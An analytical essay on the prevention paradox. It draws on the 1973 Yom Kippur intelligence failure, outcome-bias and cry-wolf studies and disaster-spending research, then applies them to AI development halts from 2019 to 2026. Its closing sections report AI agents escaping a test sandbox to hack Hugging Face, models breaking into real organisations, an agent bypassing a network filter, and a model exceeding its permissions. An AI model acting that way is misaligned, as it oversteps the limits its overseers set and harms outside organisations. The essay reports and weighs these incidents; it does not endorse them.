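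Confidence in Israel's superiority was widespread. Cohen and Davis (2012), in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, write that both Israeli and American intelligence considered an Arab attack highly illogical, and that Washington assumed until the last moment that Israel would deter one. Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, quote the historian Yigal Kipnis, who found that Israeli leaders trusted in their military superiority and American support. He adds that Meir and Dayan expected Sadat to wait for diplomacy to begin after the Israeli elections.

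But this confidence predated May. It came largely from the victory of 1967, when Israel defeated three Arab armies in six days. In 1972 an Israeli general, Uzi Narkiss, wrote that the country's main enemy was the Soviet Union and that the Arabs posed relatively minor defence problems. In early February 1973 Israel's ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told Kissinger that everything in the Middle East was fine. The events of that spring could still have strengthened such opinions.

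### What the Agranat Commission blamed

The commission's interim report of April 1974 gives three reasons for the intelligence failure. The first was the Conception, with its assumption that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range air power. The commission found that Zeira had inherited this thinking from his predecessors and that his rigidity made it worse. The second was his promise to the army that he could always give enough notice for an orderly call-up of reservists, which the commission thought he had no grounds to make. The third was that when the reports of September and October did not fit the Conception, his analysts explained them away as a defensive deployment in Syria and an exercise in Egypt.

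Neither the quiet of May nor weariness with false alarms appears among these reasons in the abridged English text of the report. That is some evidence against the cry-wolf story, but a short list of causes in an interim report can't rule out a contributing cause. The cabinet had asked the commission about the days before the war, so the commissioners had little reason to trace attitudes back to the spring, though they knew about Blue-White because Elazar testified about it. The commission also wrote two later reports, in July 1974 and January 1975, which were still secret when Avi Shlaim (1976) wrote *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*. By his account they dealt, among other things, with how the intelligence services performed after the fighting began.

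Zeira's repeated assurances that Israel would have warning of a war probably did more harm than the memory of May, because they made waiting look safe. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, says they led Meir and Dayan to expect at least two days' notice. At about 4.30 on the morning of 6 October, Zeira announced that war would begin at 18.00. It began at about 14.00, so the army had about nine and a half hours instead of 48. If the ministers had known on Friday that they would get so little notice, they might have called up the reservists despite what they remembered about the spring.

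The May alarm could have made the promise of two days' notice more believable, although there is no direct evidence that it did. Reports that an attack would come in mid-May had started to arrive in April. A minister who remembered getting several weeks' notice of a war that never happened might easily have thought two days' notice of an actual attack was a modest thing to expect.

Zeira also had extra means of collecting intelligence that he did not use. The commission criticised his "exaggerated caution" and thought these means might have revealed important information. His success in May may have made him feel that he had less need to check. But the commission's explanation, that he was too attached to the Conception, accounts for his inaction just as well.

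### How much can May explain?

Israel's leaders had told the army to be ready for war by the end of the summer, which is when it came, so they had not simply stopped believing in an attack once May passed quietly. Gelber's *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* says this directive was ignored when events put it to the test in late September and early October. The quiet of May might have contributed to that, but so might the superpower summit in June and the uneventful summer that followed. The army had ended Blue-White in August, just before the period the government had told it to prepare for.

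Blue-White may also have helped Israel in October. The army mobilised its reserves at what the Agranat Commission called unprecedented speed, and the spring's planning and extra spending may have contributed. So even if the quiet after the alert made the surprise more likely, Israel might have been worse off without the alert. But the commission found that the army still had no detailed plan for its regular forces alone to stop a surprise attack on both fronts.

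That gap suggests a cause largely unrelated to false alarms. According to Kipnis, the heads of the army had assured Meir and Dayan that the regular forces could halt an attack and soon carry the fighting into enemy territory. In Even's view, Elazar and Dayan both underestimated how hard it would be for the regular army to hold out until the reservists arrived. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* argues more broadly that Israel's leaders did not think the worst case could be very bad. A leader who believes this can take the warnings seriously and still decide not to mobilise, because he expects to lose little by waiting.

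Doran goes further in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*, arguing that Israel's leaders would have underestimated the force of the attack even if they had known it was coming. He traces their decisions in October to choices they had made three years earlier. If he is right, a better estimate from Zeira would have reduced the surprise but not prevented all of the damage.

The quiet of May is most likely to have mattered in the first five days of October, when Elazar had to decide whether to ask for reservists. The commission said he should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of that week and an extensive one by Friday morning. If Zeira had been wrong in the spring, or had made no famous forecast, Elazar might have trusted him less and asked sooner. A call-up at the beginning of the week would have brought reservists to the front in time, but one on Friday morning would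 have given them little more than a day, about half of what the army's plans required.

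## How do people respond after an alarm that seems false?

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, and a lucky escape can make them take more risks. Some studies find that people are more likely to ignore the next warning after a false alarm, known as the cry-wolf effect, but others find little or no such effect. Most of this research concerns luck or hazards that missed, so it is only indirect evidence of how people respond after a precaution averts a threat.

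### Judging a choice by its result

Ministers who trusted Zeira more because May 1973 was quiet were making a common mistake. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on it with students. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (an inexcusable mistake) to 3 (a clearly correct choice). Their average rating was 0.85 when they read that the man had survived and −0.05 when they read that he had died, although the doctor had faced the same odds.

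Only 20 students took part in this first experiment, and each rated both versions, with other cases in between. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller than it was. Even so, a good outcome raised the average rating by 0.70 across seven pairs of cases. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people who each read about only one outcome, and found the same bias.

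Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven had still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight believed that they had ignored the outcomes, but none of the four had.

It can be reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome if we don't know what the person who made it knew. For example, an electrician whose customers keep having fires is probably a bad one. Baron and Hershey therefore gave the students all the relevant probabilities, so that they could learn nothing more about the doctor's judgement from the outcome. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey also explained that other hospital staff carried out the procedures. The students still expected a doctor whose case had ended badly to be slightly less competent in future, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

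Outcomes also affected whom the students would trust next. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate chose a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn from it was red. Of the 56 who read that the classmate had won twice, 18 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read that the classmate had lost twice, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. More than half of the students in each group did not change their minds.

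Outcome bias alone does not explain the prevention paradox, because it should have the opposite effect. When a precaution works, the outcome is good, so people who judge by outcomes should overrate the precaution. For example, a homeowner who has gone ten years without a fire should think too highly of her electrician.

One of the medical cases fits this prediction. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm for 20% of healthy women. Among 100 such women, it would flag 4 who had cancer and 19 who didn't. Even a positive result would therefore raise her chance to only about 17%, which is too low for immediate treatment under their rule, so the X-ray isn't worth its cost and danger. Yet when the woman turned out to be healthy, the 41 students in this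 experiment approved of the X-ray, giving a doctor who had ordered it 16.8 on a scale from −30 to 30 and a doctor who had skipped it −1.0.

The homeowner would resent the repair only if she assumed that her house would have been fine without it, so that she had paid for nothing. In another experiment, which tested something similar, forty students rated a man who took a certain $200 instead of gambling on an 80% chance of $300. They rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. So they gave a cautious person more credit when they knew what he had avoided.

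The homeowner never learns what would have happened without the precaution. If she imagines that she would have been fine, she will probably think less of the precaution, as the students did. But the students were always told what would have happened, so the experiment doesn't show what people assume when they aren't told.

### When luck looks like safety

Dillon defines a near miss in *Close encounters* as an event in which a person has a real expectation of disaster but escapes it by chance. For example, a homeowner has had a near miss if an electrician replaced the wrong circuit and the dangerous one happens not to start a fire. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because people count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards.

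Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that hearing about earlier near misses can make people underestimate the danger of the next storm. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. But the studies used hypothetical scenarios, so they measured what people said they would do, not what they did as a storm approached.

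A near miss can make people complacent or more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. If trees happen to stop a mudslide before it reaches a man's house, he may conclude that the house is in a safe place, or he may see that it was nearly buried. Dillon calls the first interpretation a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. She found that people were more likely to protect themselves when the description of an event drew attention to the harm it had almost done.

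She also thinks near misses change how bad people expect a disaster to be, rather than how likely they think it is. If so, the man may agree there is a 10% chance of another mudslide and still not move, because he no longer pictures his house under the mud. Officials who only repeat the 10% figure would then be telling him something he already accepts.

These findings don't fully apply to successful precautions. The danger usually remains after a near miss, so relaxing is a mistake, but a homeowner whose faulty wiring has been repaired is right to worry less about it. She would be wrong only if she also concluded that the old wiring had been safe or that the electrician's next warning deserved less attention. A study that measured only how safe people felt would count both justified and mistaken relief as complacency.

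### What voters reward

Voters have to judge precautions that they did not choose and may never have heard of. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined federal disaster spending and votes in 3,141 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings between elections. They estimated that when relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection or earthquake planning, brought no detectable gain.

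This happened even though preparedness worked. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and the next dollar would probably prevent less damage, since governments tend to start with the most urgent projects.

A president who cared only about re-election would have little reason to prevent a flood. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief spending. At that rate, $1 million of relief would win about 37 votes. The same amount spent on flood protection would win none, though it would save people around $15 million. It would also leave the president with fewer victims to help before the next election. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

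Besides votes, public criticism may help explain this imbalance. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief had grown partly because people blamed the government for failing to help victims of events such as Hurricane Andrew. A president can expect blame for a bungled rescue, but hardly anyone complains about the lack of a flood wall before there is a flood.

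The prevention paradox is one of several explanations Healy and Malhotra list for how people voted, since voters can't observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations. Their tests point at least partly to a simpler explanation. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and gave no detectable reward for collective relief, such as money to clear debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so voters may have been rewarding direct payments rather than relief as such. In that case, a farmer could understand that a levee had saved his town and still feel more grateful for a cheque.

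Healy and Malhotra also found that voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. So the reason can't just be that one president builds a levee and a successor gets the credit.

A disaster elsewhere can show people what their own precautions are for. Experts had warned about weak levees in California's Central Valley before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control, whose supporters had cited Katrina in the official ballot argument. In Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not directly protect, 67% voted for it. The vote doesn't prove that Katrina changed the result, but it shows that voters will sometimes pay for protection before they are flooded themselves.

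### Do voters really dislike prevention?

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and never asked people what they wanted. Gilens and his colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% preferred relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

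Gilens and colleagues tested how firm these opinions were by giving people arguments for each side in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for prevention and 0.72 among those who had read both sides. Average support for putting relief first was 0.61 among people who had read only the arguments for relief and 0.55 among those who had read both sides. People also preferred hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. In real referendums, measures to prevent disasters passed about as often as other measures.

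Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would like to reward prevention but seldom hear about it. Television crews covering a flood are still there when the relief money arrives, but few reporters cover the reinforcement of a levee. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, state legislators responded to information about voters' preferences but were still more willing to spend on relief.

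Researchers can also interpret the same survey answers in opposite ways. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief, and the median person gave 48% to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain why people oppose long-term preparation, while Gilens and colleagues point out that 48% is far more than the share the government spends on it. Gilens and colleagues seem to be right, since someone who would spend nearly half the money on preparation can hardly be said to oppose it. Washington University in St. Louis' *Preparation versus relief* (2021) adds that, in Bechtel and Mannino's study, lack of experience with disasters did not explain opposition to preparedness. That counts against the idea that people undervalue protection because they have never experienced a disaster.

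But the surveys don't refute the prevention paradox. Gilens and colleagues told respondents that prevention is when the government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", which assumes a disaster to prevent. They didn't ask anyone to judge an expensive levee after ten dry years. A voter could prefer prevention to relief and still suspect that that levee was a waste of money.

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials are wrong to expect voters to punish them for spending on prevention. He adds that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is bipartisan and not wasteful, and if officials explain that it is needed to avoid catastrophic losses. These conditions matter a great deal after a decade without a disaster, because people will argue about whether the spending was wasteful.

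### Do people heed the next warning?

In laboratory work on the cry-wolf effect, published in 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks and then cancelled the threat. When he threatened them again, they tended to show less fear. This is fairly direct evidence that a cancelled threat can weaken the response to the next one, but less fear does not necessarily mean less action, since a calm person may still evacuate and a frightened one may freeze. Unlike people facing a storm, the volunteers also had good reason to relax because the experimenter could have been bluffing.

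In 1996, people in South Carolina left their homes ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which missed them and struck North Carolina. Hurricane Fran threatened the area later that year. In a 1998 study, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter examined how people had decided whether to leave. Dillon reports that they found no cry-wolf effect, and that the unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in decisions about Fran.

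The study examined real storms and real evacuation decisions, a great advantage over laboratory experiments. But it covered only one apparent false alarm, and a sensible person would not stop trusting forecasters because one hurricane turned away. People in South Carolina could also see that Bertha had been dangerous, because it hit neighboring North Carolina.

The findings on tornadoes are more worrying. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of the warnings had been false. Casualties matter more than survey answers, but they don't show how people responded to the warnings. The victims may have ignored the warning, or they may have had nowhere safe to go. A statistical comparison can adjust only for measured differences between places.

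In a 2019 study, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed people in the south-eastern United States and found little sign that false alarms made them complacent about tornado warnings. People's impressions of how often the warnings were false did not match the actual rates where they lived.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement probably arises because people don't always do what they say they would do. In *Imagining Worse than Reality*, Reinhardt compared people who had evacuated from real hurricanes with people who answered questions about imaginary ones, and found that the imaginary disasters produced stronger reactions. If nearly everyone tells a researcher that they would take shelter, a cry-wolf effect will be hard to detect in a survey even where there is one.

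Hypothetical scenarios could also exaggerate an effect. A person who reads three paragraphs about a hurricane, one of which describes a near miss, has little other information to base a decision on. During a real storm, the same person would see the sky darken and the neighbours loading their cars, so the near miss might matter much less.

The studies also use different false-alarm rates. Simmons and Sutter used the actual rate in each area, while a survey can ask people what they believe the rate is. If the two are unrelated, a finding about one may not hold for the other. A man could hear a siren every spring, see no tornado, and gradually stop going to the cellar without forming an opinion about what share of warnings are false. If a tornado killed him, the casualty figures would include his death, but if a survey had asked him for the rate, he might have guessed.

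The cost of responding should matter too. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the danger is real, it is worth taking when the chance of the danger is greater than C/L. Suppose going down to the cellar costs a family the equivalent of $10 in lost time and would prevent a loss of $100,000 if a tornado hit. They should go whenever the chance of a hit is above 1 in 10,000. If a few false alarms lower their estimate from 5% to 1%, they should still go.

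But if leaving home for several days costs people $2,000 and would prevent the same $100,000 loss, they should leave only if the chance of that loss is above 2%. The same false alarms would then give them a good reason to stay. Calling up reservists, as Israel did in October 1973, costs a government much more than either precaution.

On this reasoning, false alarms should do the most damage to warnings that are hard to obey, but these studies suggest the opposite. Dow and Cutter found no cry-wolf effect for evacuation, which is difficult, while Simmons and Sutter found more tornado casualties where false alarms had been more common, although taking shelter is often easy. Either difficulty matters less than the calculation suggests, or some other difference between the cases outweighed it.

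The number of alarms may be one such difference. Bertha was a single alarm, whereas the tornado study compared places by how common false warnings had been over time. Someone who trusts a forecaster after one mistake may reasonably stop after twenty.

Another difference may be whether people knew why nothing had happened. Anyone with a television could see that Bertha had gone to North Carolina, but a family that shelters after a tornado warning may never learn whether a tornado passed two miles away or never formed. Dillon's work makes this explanation plausible, because people in her studies took more care when they knew how close the harm had come. But Dow and Cutter could not test it, because they compared two actual storms and could not control who learned why Bertha had missed them.

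A weaker response to later alarms isn't always a mistake. To show that a cry-wolf effect was endangering a town, researchers would need evidence that the town's sirens were more reliable than residents believed.

### Threats that somebody removed

These studies leave the homeowner's situation largely untested. Bertha missed South Carolina because of its path, not because of anything the state did. Breznitz cancelled his own threats. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines responses to hurricanes and to a storm that threatened an oil rig, but it covers only good outcomes that depended on chance. It expressly excludes cases in which somebody averts a crisis through a heroic last-minute effort. Healy and Malhotra did study precautions that prevented damage, but they did not separate counties where a flood wall had held back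 a flood from counties where the river had never risen.

A threat that somebody averted could affect people in two opposite ways. They might give the person who warned them more credit, as students did when they learned that a cautious man had avoided a losing gamble. Or they might learn only that everything turned out fine, and take the next warning less seriously. Studies of hazards that missed don't show which response is more common, because precautions didn't stop those hazards.

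An experiment could test this by varying only what people are told about why nothing happened. Everyone would read about a town where engineers warn that a dam may fail, the council pays $5 million for emergency repairs, and the dam holds through a wet winter. One group would also read that the engineers found a deep crack and sealed it just before the water rose. A second would read that the repair missed the crack, but the heaviest rain fell in the next valley. A third would read that a faulty gauge caused the alarm and the dam had always been sound. A fourth would get no explanation. Everyone would then rate the engineers, decide how much to spend on their next request, and say whether they would leave home if the engineers told them to.

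The readers who got no explanation would be the most informative. If they judged the engineers as though the alarm had been false, that would be good evidence for the prevention paradox, because it would show that people tend to assume there was never any danger. If their ratings were closer to those of readers who knew about the sealed crack, people would be giving precautions more credit than the paradox predicts. The experiment would still measure only what people say about an imaginary dam. To find out what they do, researchers could compare how many people left home at the next evacuation order in towns where a flood barrier had visibly held back high water and in similar towns where the water never came near it.

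## Why could an averted AI emergency weaken the case for later halts?

An averted AI emergency could weaken the case for later halts because nobody can observe what a halted system would have done. The losses from stopping it would be easy to see, the company that stopped it would hold most of the evidence, and many people already suspect such companies of exaggerating. A halt here means a decision to stop or suspend the training, release or operation of an AI system because of a feared danger. AI companies announced several halts in the summer and autumn of 2026. The public had heard earlier warnings about AI and often misremembered them.

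### What did OpenAI claim about GPT-2?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text a user typed. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one. Critics often recall that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and the story has become a joke because free chatbots now write far better.

The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, was more cautious than the joke suggests. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It called withholding the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

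Outsiders can judge OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model unusually well because the delay ended. In August 2019 two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the model, and three months later anyone could download the original. No great wave of fake news written by GPT-2 followed. Some spammers may have used it undetected, but the danger from that model was evidently small, so a sceptic who calls the delay a false alarm is close to right. OpenAI still correctly predicted the kind of misuse, since people now use later models to write spam.

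Fortune (2026) reported in April that Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had also been labelled "too dangerous" for public release. People feared GPT-2 because it wrote plausible prose, whereas Mythos can reportedly find unknown security flaws and turn them into weapons without human help. The danger from GPT-2 turned out to be small, but that is hardly evidence about the danger from Mythos. A reader who knows GPT-2 only as a joke may still expect Mythos to become one too.

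### Did the 2023 letter cry wolf?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

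The signatories of the letter asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. They did not predict a disaster within six months, or give any date for losing control, so the absence of a disaster by October 2023 does not prove them wrong. They can't take credit for that absence either, because the leading laboratories did not agree to the pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter.

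Some campaigners made much bolder claims elsewhere. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year's AI panic, quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as saying there "won't be any humans on the planet in the not-too-distant future". It also quotes Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture, who doubted that humanity would survive the decade. Techdirt blames this kind of talk for a backlash. Few people distinguish what an institute's letter asked for from what its best-known member told an interviewer, so the letter may have lost credibility because of claims it did not contain.

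### The halts of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in a sandbox, an enclosed test environment. Agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

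The halts came soon afterwards. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of danger in its safety rules, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also put off its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

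OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By 25 September it had announced a much wider pause, covering all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident five days earlier, in which an agent in training bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

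The homeowner's four histories apply to each of these halts. If training had continued during the two weeks in August, an agent might have hacked another company. OpenAI might have postponed the work anyway for lack of computing power. The fault might have been confined to the test sandbox, so that ordinary training was safe. Or the dangerous run might have been one that OpenAI did not pause. The incident of 20 September does show that a problem remained after the August measures, just as a fire in a cable the electrician missed shows that his warning was sound. But the incident, in which an agent contacted a chatbot without permission, was very minor.

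### A system that nobody runs

Switching off a single model is a nearly perfect precaution, so e in the earlier formula is close to 1 while the model stays off. Two weeks without an incident during that time should hardly change anyone's mind about the danger.

The timing of a halt affects how easily its supporters can later show that the danger was real. A company that shelves a finished model can keep testing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and the results can serve as evidence. If a company stops before training starts, it has no model to test. The 2023 letter called for this kind of halt. It would protect people from dangers that testers might miss, but its supporters could never point to a particular model and describe what it would have done.

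A rival that doesn't halt could supply some of the missing evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 30% chance of doing obvious harm within a year. If a rival runs such a model for a year without harm, the observer should lower the 50% to about 41%. If three rivals do so independently, it should fall to about 26%. In practice it should fall less, because the rivals would probably have read about the accident at the company that halted and fixed their own sandboxes.

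The company holds most of the other evidence. Anybody could check the Y2K fault by subtracting 60 from 00. To check whether GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its permissions, an outsider would need the model, a lot of computing power and the records of earlier tests. A phrase such as "did not reliably stay within its limits" could describe one failure in ten tasks or one in ten thousand, and these would justify very different precautions. Outside investigators published reports on the July incident, but they depended on OpenAI for access.

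A company also has good reason to withhold details, since an exact account of how an agent escaped might help someone repeat it. It has self-interested reasons too, such as fear of lawsuits, and readers who can't tell which reason applies may assume the worst.

Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists and politicians have taken the industry's word for the danger because they assume the people who build the technology must know best. Even if the industry is right, that is a weak basis for a halt, because people who believe a warning only because of who gave it have no reason to keep believing it if the speaker's reputation suffers.

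### The price of stopping

When a company pauses a model, everyone can see that the product is late, as customers wait, investors worry, and rivals sell to those customers. If the pause prevented a hack, nobody can point to it as evidence that the delay was worthwhile.

A wave of computer failures in November 2026 showed how the disruption caused by prevention can be easier to see than the harm it averts. On Friday the 13th, the American aviation authority stopped every flight in the country. Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, describes getting off his plane in Boston and driving home to Washington. Over the next few days, an airline and several banks also had failures. According to Townhall's *Former National Security Official Offers Interesting Reason for Wave of Outages* (2026), Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected that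 defenders, rather than hackers, had caused the failures. She said organisations were using AI to find flaws in their own code, and some of the hurried repairs were breaking things.

Neuberger said she expected this but did not claim to have investigated it. Thompson lists rushed fixes among several causes, along with more attackers using AI and years of neglected technology. But if Neuberger is right about some of the failures, passengers were stranded by a precaution whose benefits they couldn't see, much like the people in Florida whose bills arrived a month late because of a Y2K repair. A halt is much more drastic than a repair, and switching off a system that airlines or banks depended on would anger more people.

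Dependence on AI is growing. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, finds that the most useful lesson Y2K offers about AI comes from the late 1990s, when people discovered how many services relied on computers they never saw. He notes that banks, telecommunications firms and oil companies are now building AI into their work, so even people who refuse to use it may come to rely on it.

The case for later halts could weaken even if no one misjudges an earlier one. Suppose a halt would cost $1 billion and prevent a loss of $100 billion if the danger is real. The halt is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 1%. If the same halt costs $20 billion a few years later because hospitals and banks use the system, that chance has to be above 20%. A government might therefore be consistent in ordering the first halt and refusing the second.

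### Who gains from an alarm?

Strom (2026), who writes for the conservative site Hot Air, is among the most suspicious of the sceptical writers of September 2026. In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, he says there is much circumstantial evidence that somebody planned the panic in advance and staged the incidents behind it. His main example is Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive story ready before Coxon posted his warning, and Democrats in Congress had already written bills.

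None of this is very surprising, since people who want publicity often talk to a newspaper first and legislators keep draft bills ready. Strom concedes that "there is no direct proof", and he says it is speculation that OpenAI knew its sandbox was defective. His argument about motive is stronger. In a second article the same day, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, he argues that the leading companies want to form a cartel that is too big to fail, which would rescue them from their financial troubles. He also grants that AI has real dangers, including cyberattacks and control over what people can find out.

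Similar suspicions appear across the political spectrum. On the right, PJ Media's *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026) says alarm could help AI companies by advertising their product as revolutionary, giving them a reason to shut out competitors, and protecting them in court if they have followed official rules. On the left, Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) mocks salesmen who frighten people about what they are selling. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, observes that someone from the industry predicts our extinction whenever AI drops out of the news. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees a more immediate danger in letting AI companies decide how they are governed.

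These motives are real, but a company that has them can still be right about the danger. A halt also costs a company more than a warning does. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, he gave up almost nothing by publishing the essay, and it is reasonable to ask what he hoped to gain from it. A company that shelves a major release a few weeks before the date gives up sales, and it could have had the publicity without losing them. A two-week pause is weaker evidence of sincerity, because the engineers might have needed the time anyway.

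Townhall's *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026) sensibly checks AI companies' warnings against their other conduct. It says that Anthropic built a fully automated, AI-controlled biological laboratory, although AI-designed plagues are a standard part of the doomsday case, and that OpenAI is resisting legal liability for harm its products cause. This doesn't show that the warnings are insincere, since someone can believe in a danger and still not want to pay for the harm. But when a company halts one project while taking similar risks in another, people have good reason to wonder how it chose which one to halt.

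Most of these articles appeared in mid-September, before OpenAI announced its widest pause and long before anyone could have seen whether a disaster would follow. Their writers therefore doubted the alarm from the start, rather than mistaking a successful halt for a false alarm. If nothing happens after the halts, they will probably feel they were right.

### Do the incidents answer the sceptics?

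Unlike the homeowner, defenders of the halts can point to harm that everyone can see, because the agents did break into Hugging Face. RedState's *OpenAI and Anthropic Run a Crisis Psyop* (2026), which relays a *New York Post* report, plays the breaches down as "blips" but doesn't deny that they happened. Like the scorched insulation, this harm is evidence from before the precaution.

People disagree about what the harm proves. Akhil Verghese, who founded an AI software company, told the newspaper that the models had done "exactly what they were told to do" without adequate guardrails. Abhi Kumar, who co-founded another, said that the sandbox had a live route to the internet and that nobody was watching. Strom likewise blames a defective sandbox and says the AI had not gone rogue.

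They could well be right, but then they have given an excellent argument for a pause. If a sandbox leaks, its owner should stop using it until someone has fixed it, whatever the agents inside were trying to do. Dangerous wiring puts a homeowner at the same risk whether a careless builder installed it badly or it decayed.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for Coxon's warning. A break-in at one company is a reason to think another is more likely, but it is little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. Someone who justifies a two-week pause by pointing to human extinction invites people to judge the pause by whether extinction looked close, even though a leaking sandbox was enough to justify it.

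### Failed forecasts of doom

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) compares fears about AI with earlier predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, the historian Arnold Toynbee expected an even worse war to follow. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear world war and that he did not believe anything could be done to prevent it. The Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired. Alarmists then moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and Mueller thinks they are now left with AI.

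Others list similar failures. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* cites a 1964 magazine article that announced an age of famine, and says we got an age of obesity instead. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) jokes that demand for technological apocalypses greatly exceeds supply. These failures are a fair reason to start with a low estimate when somebody predicts the end of the world. But no list of extinction predictions could include one that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. Palladium also accepts that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

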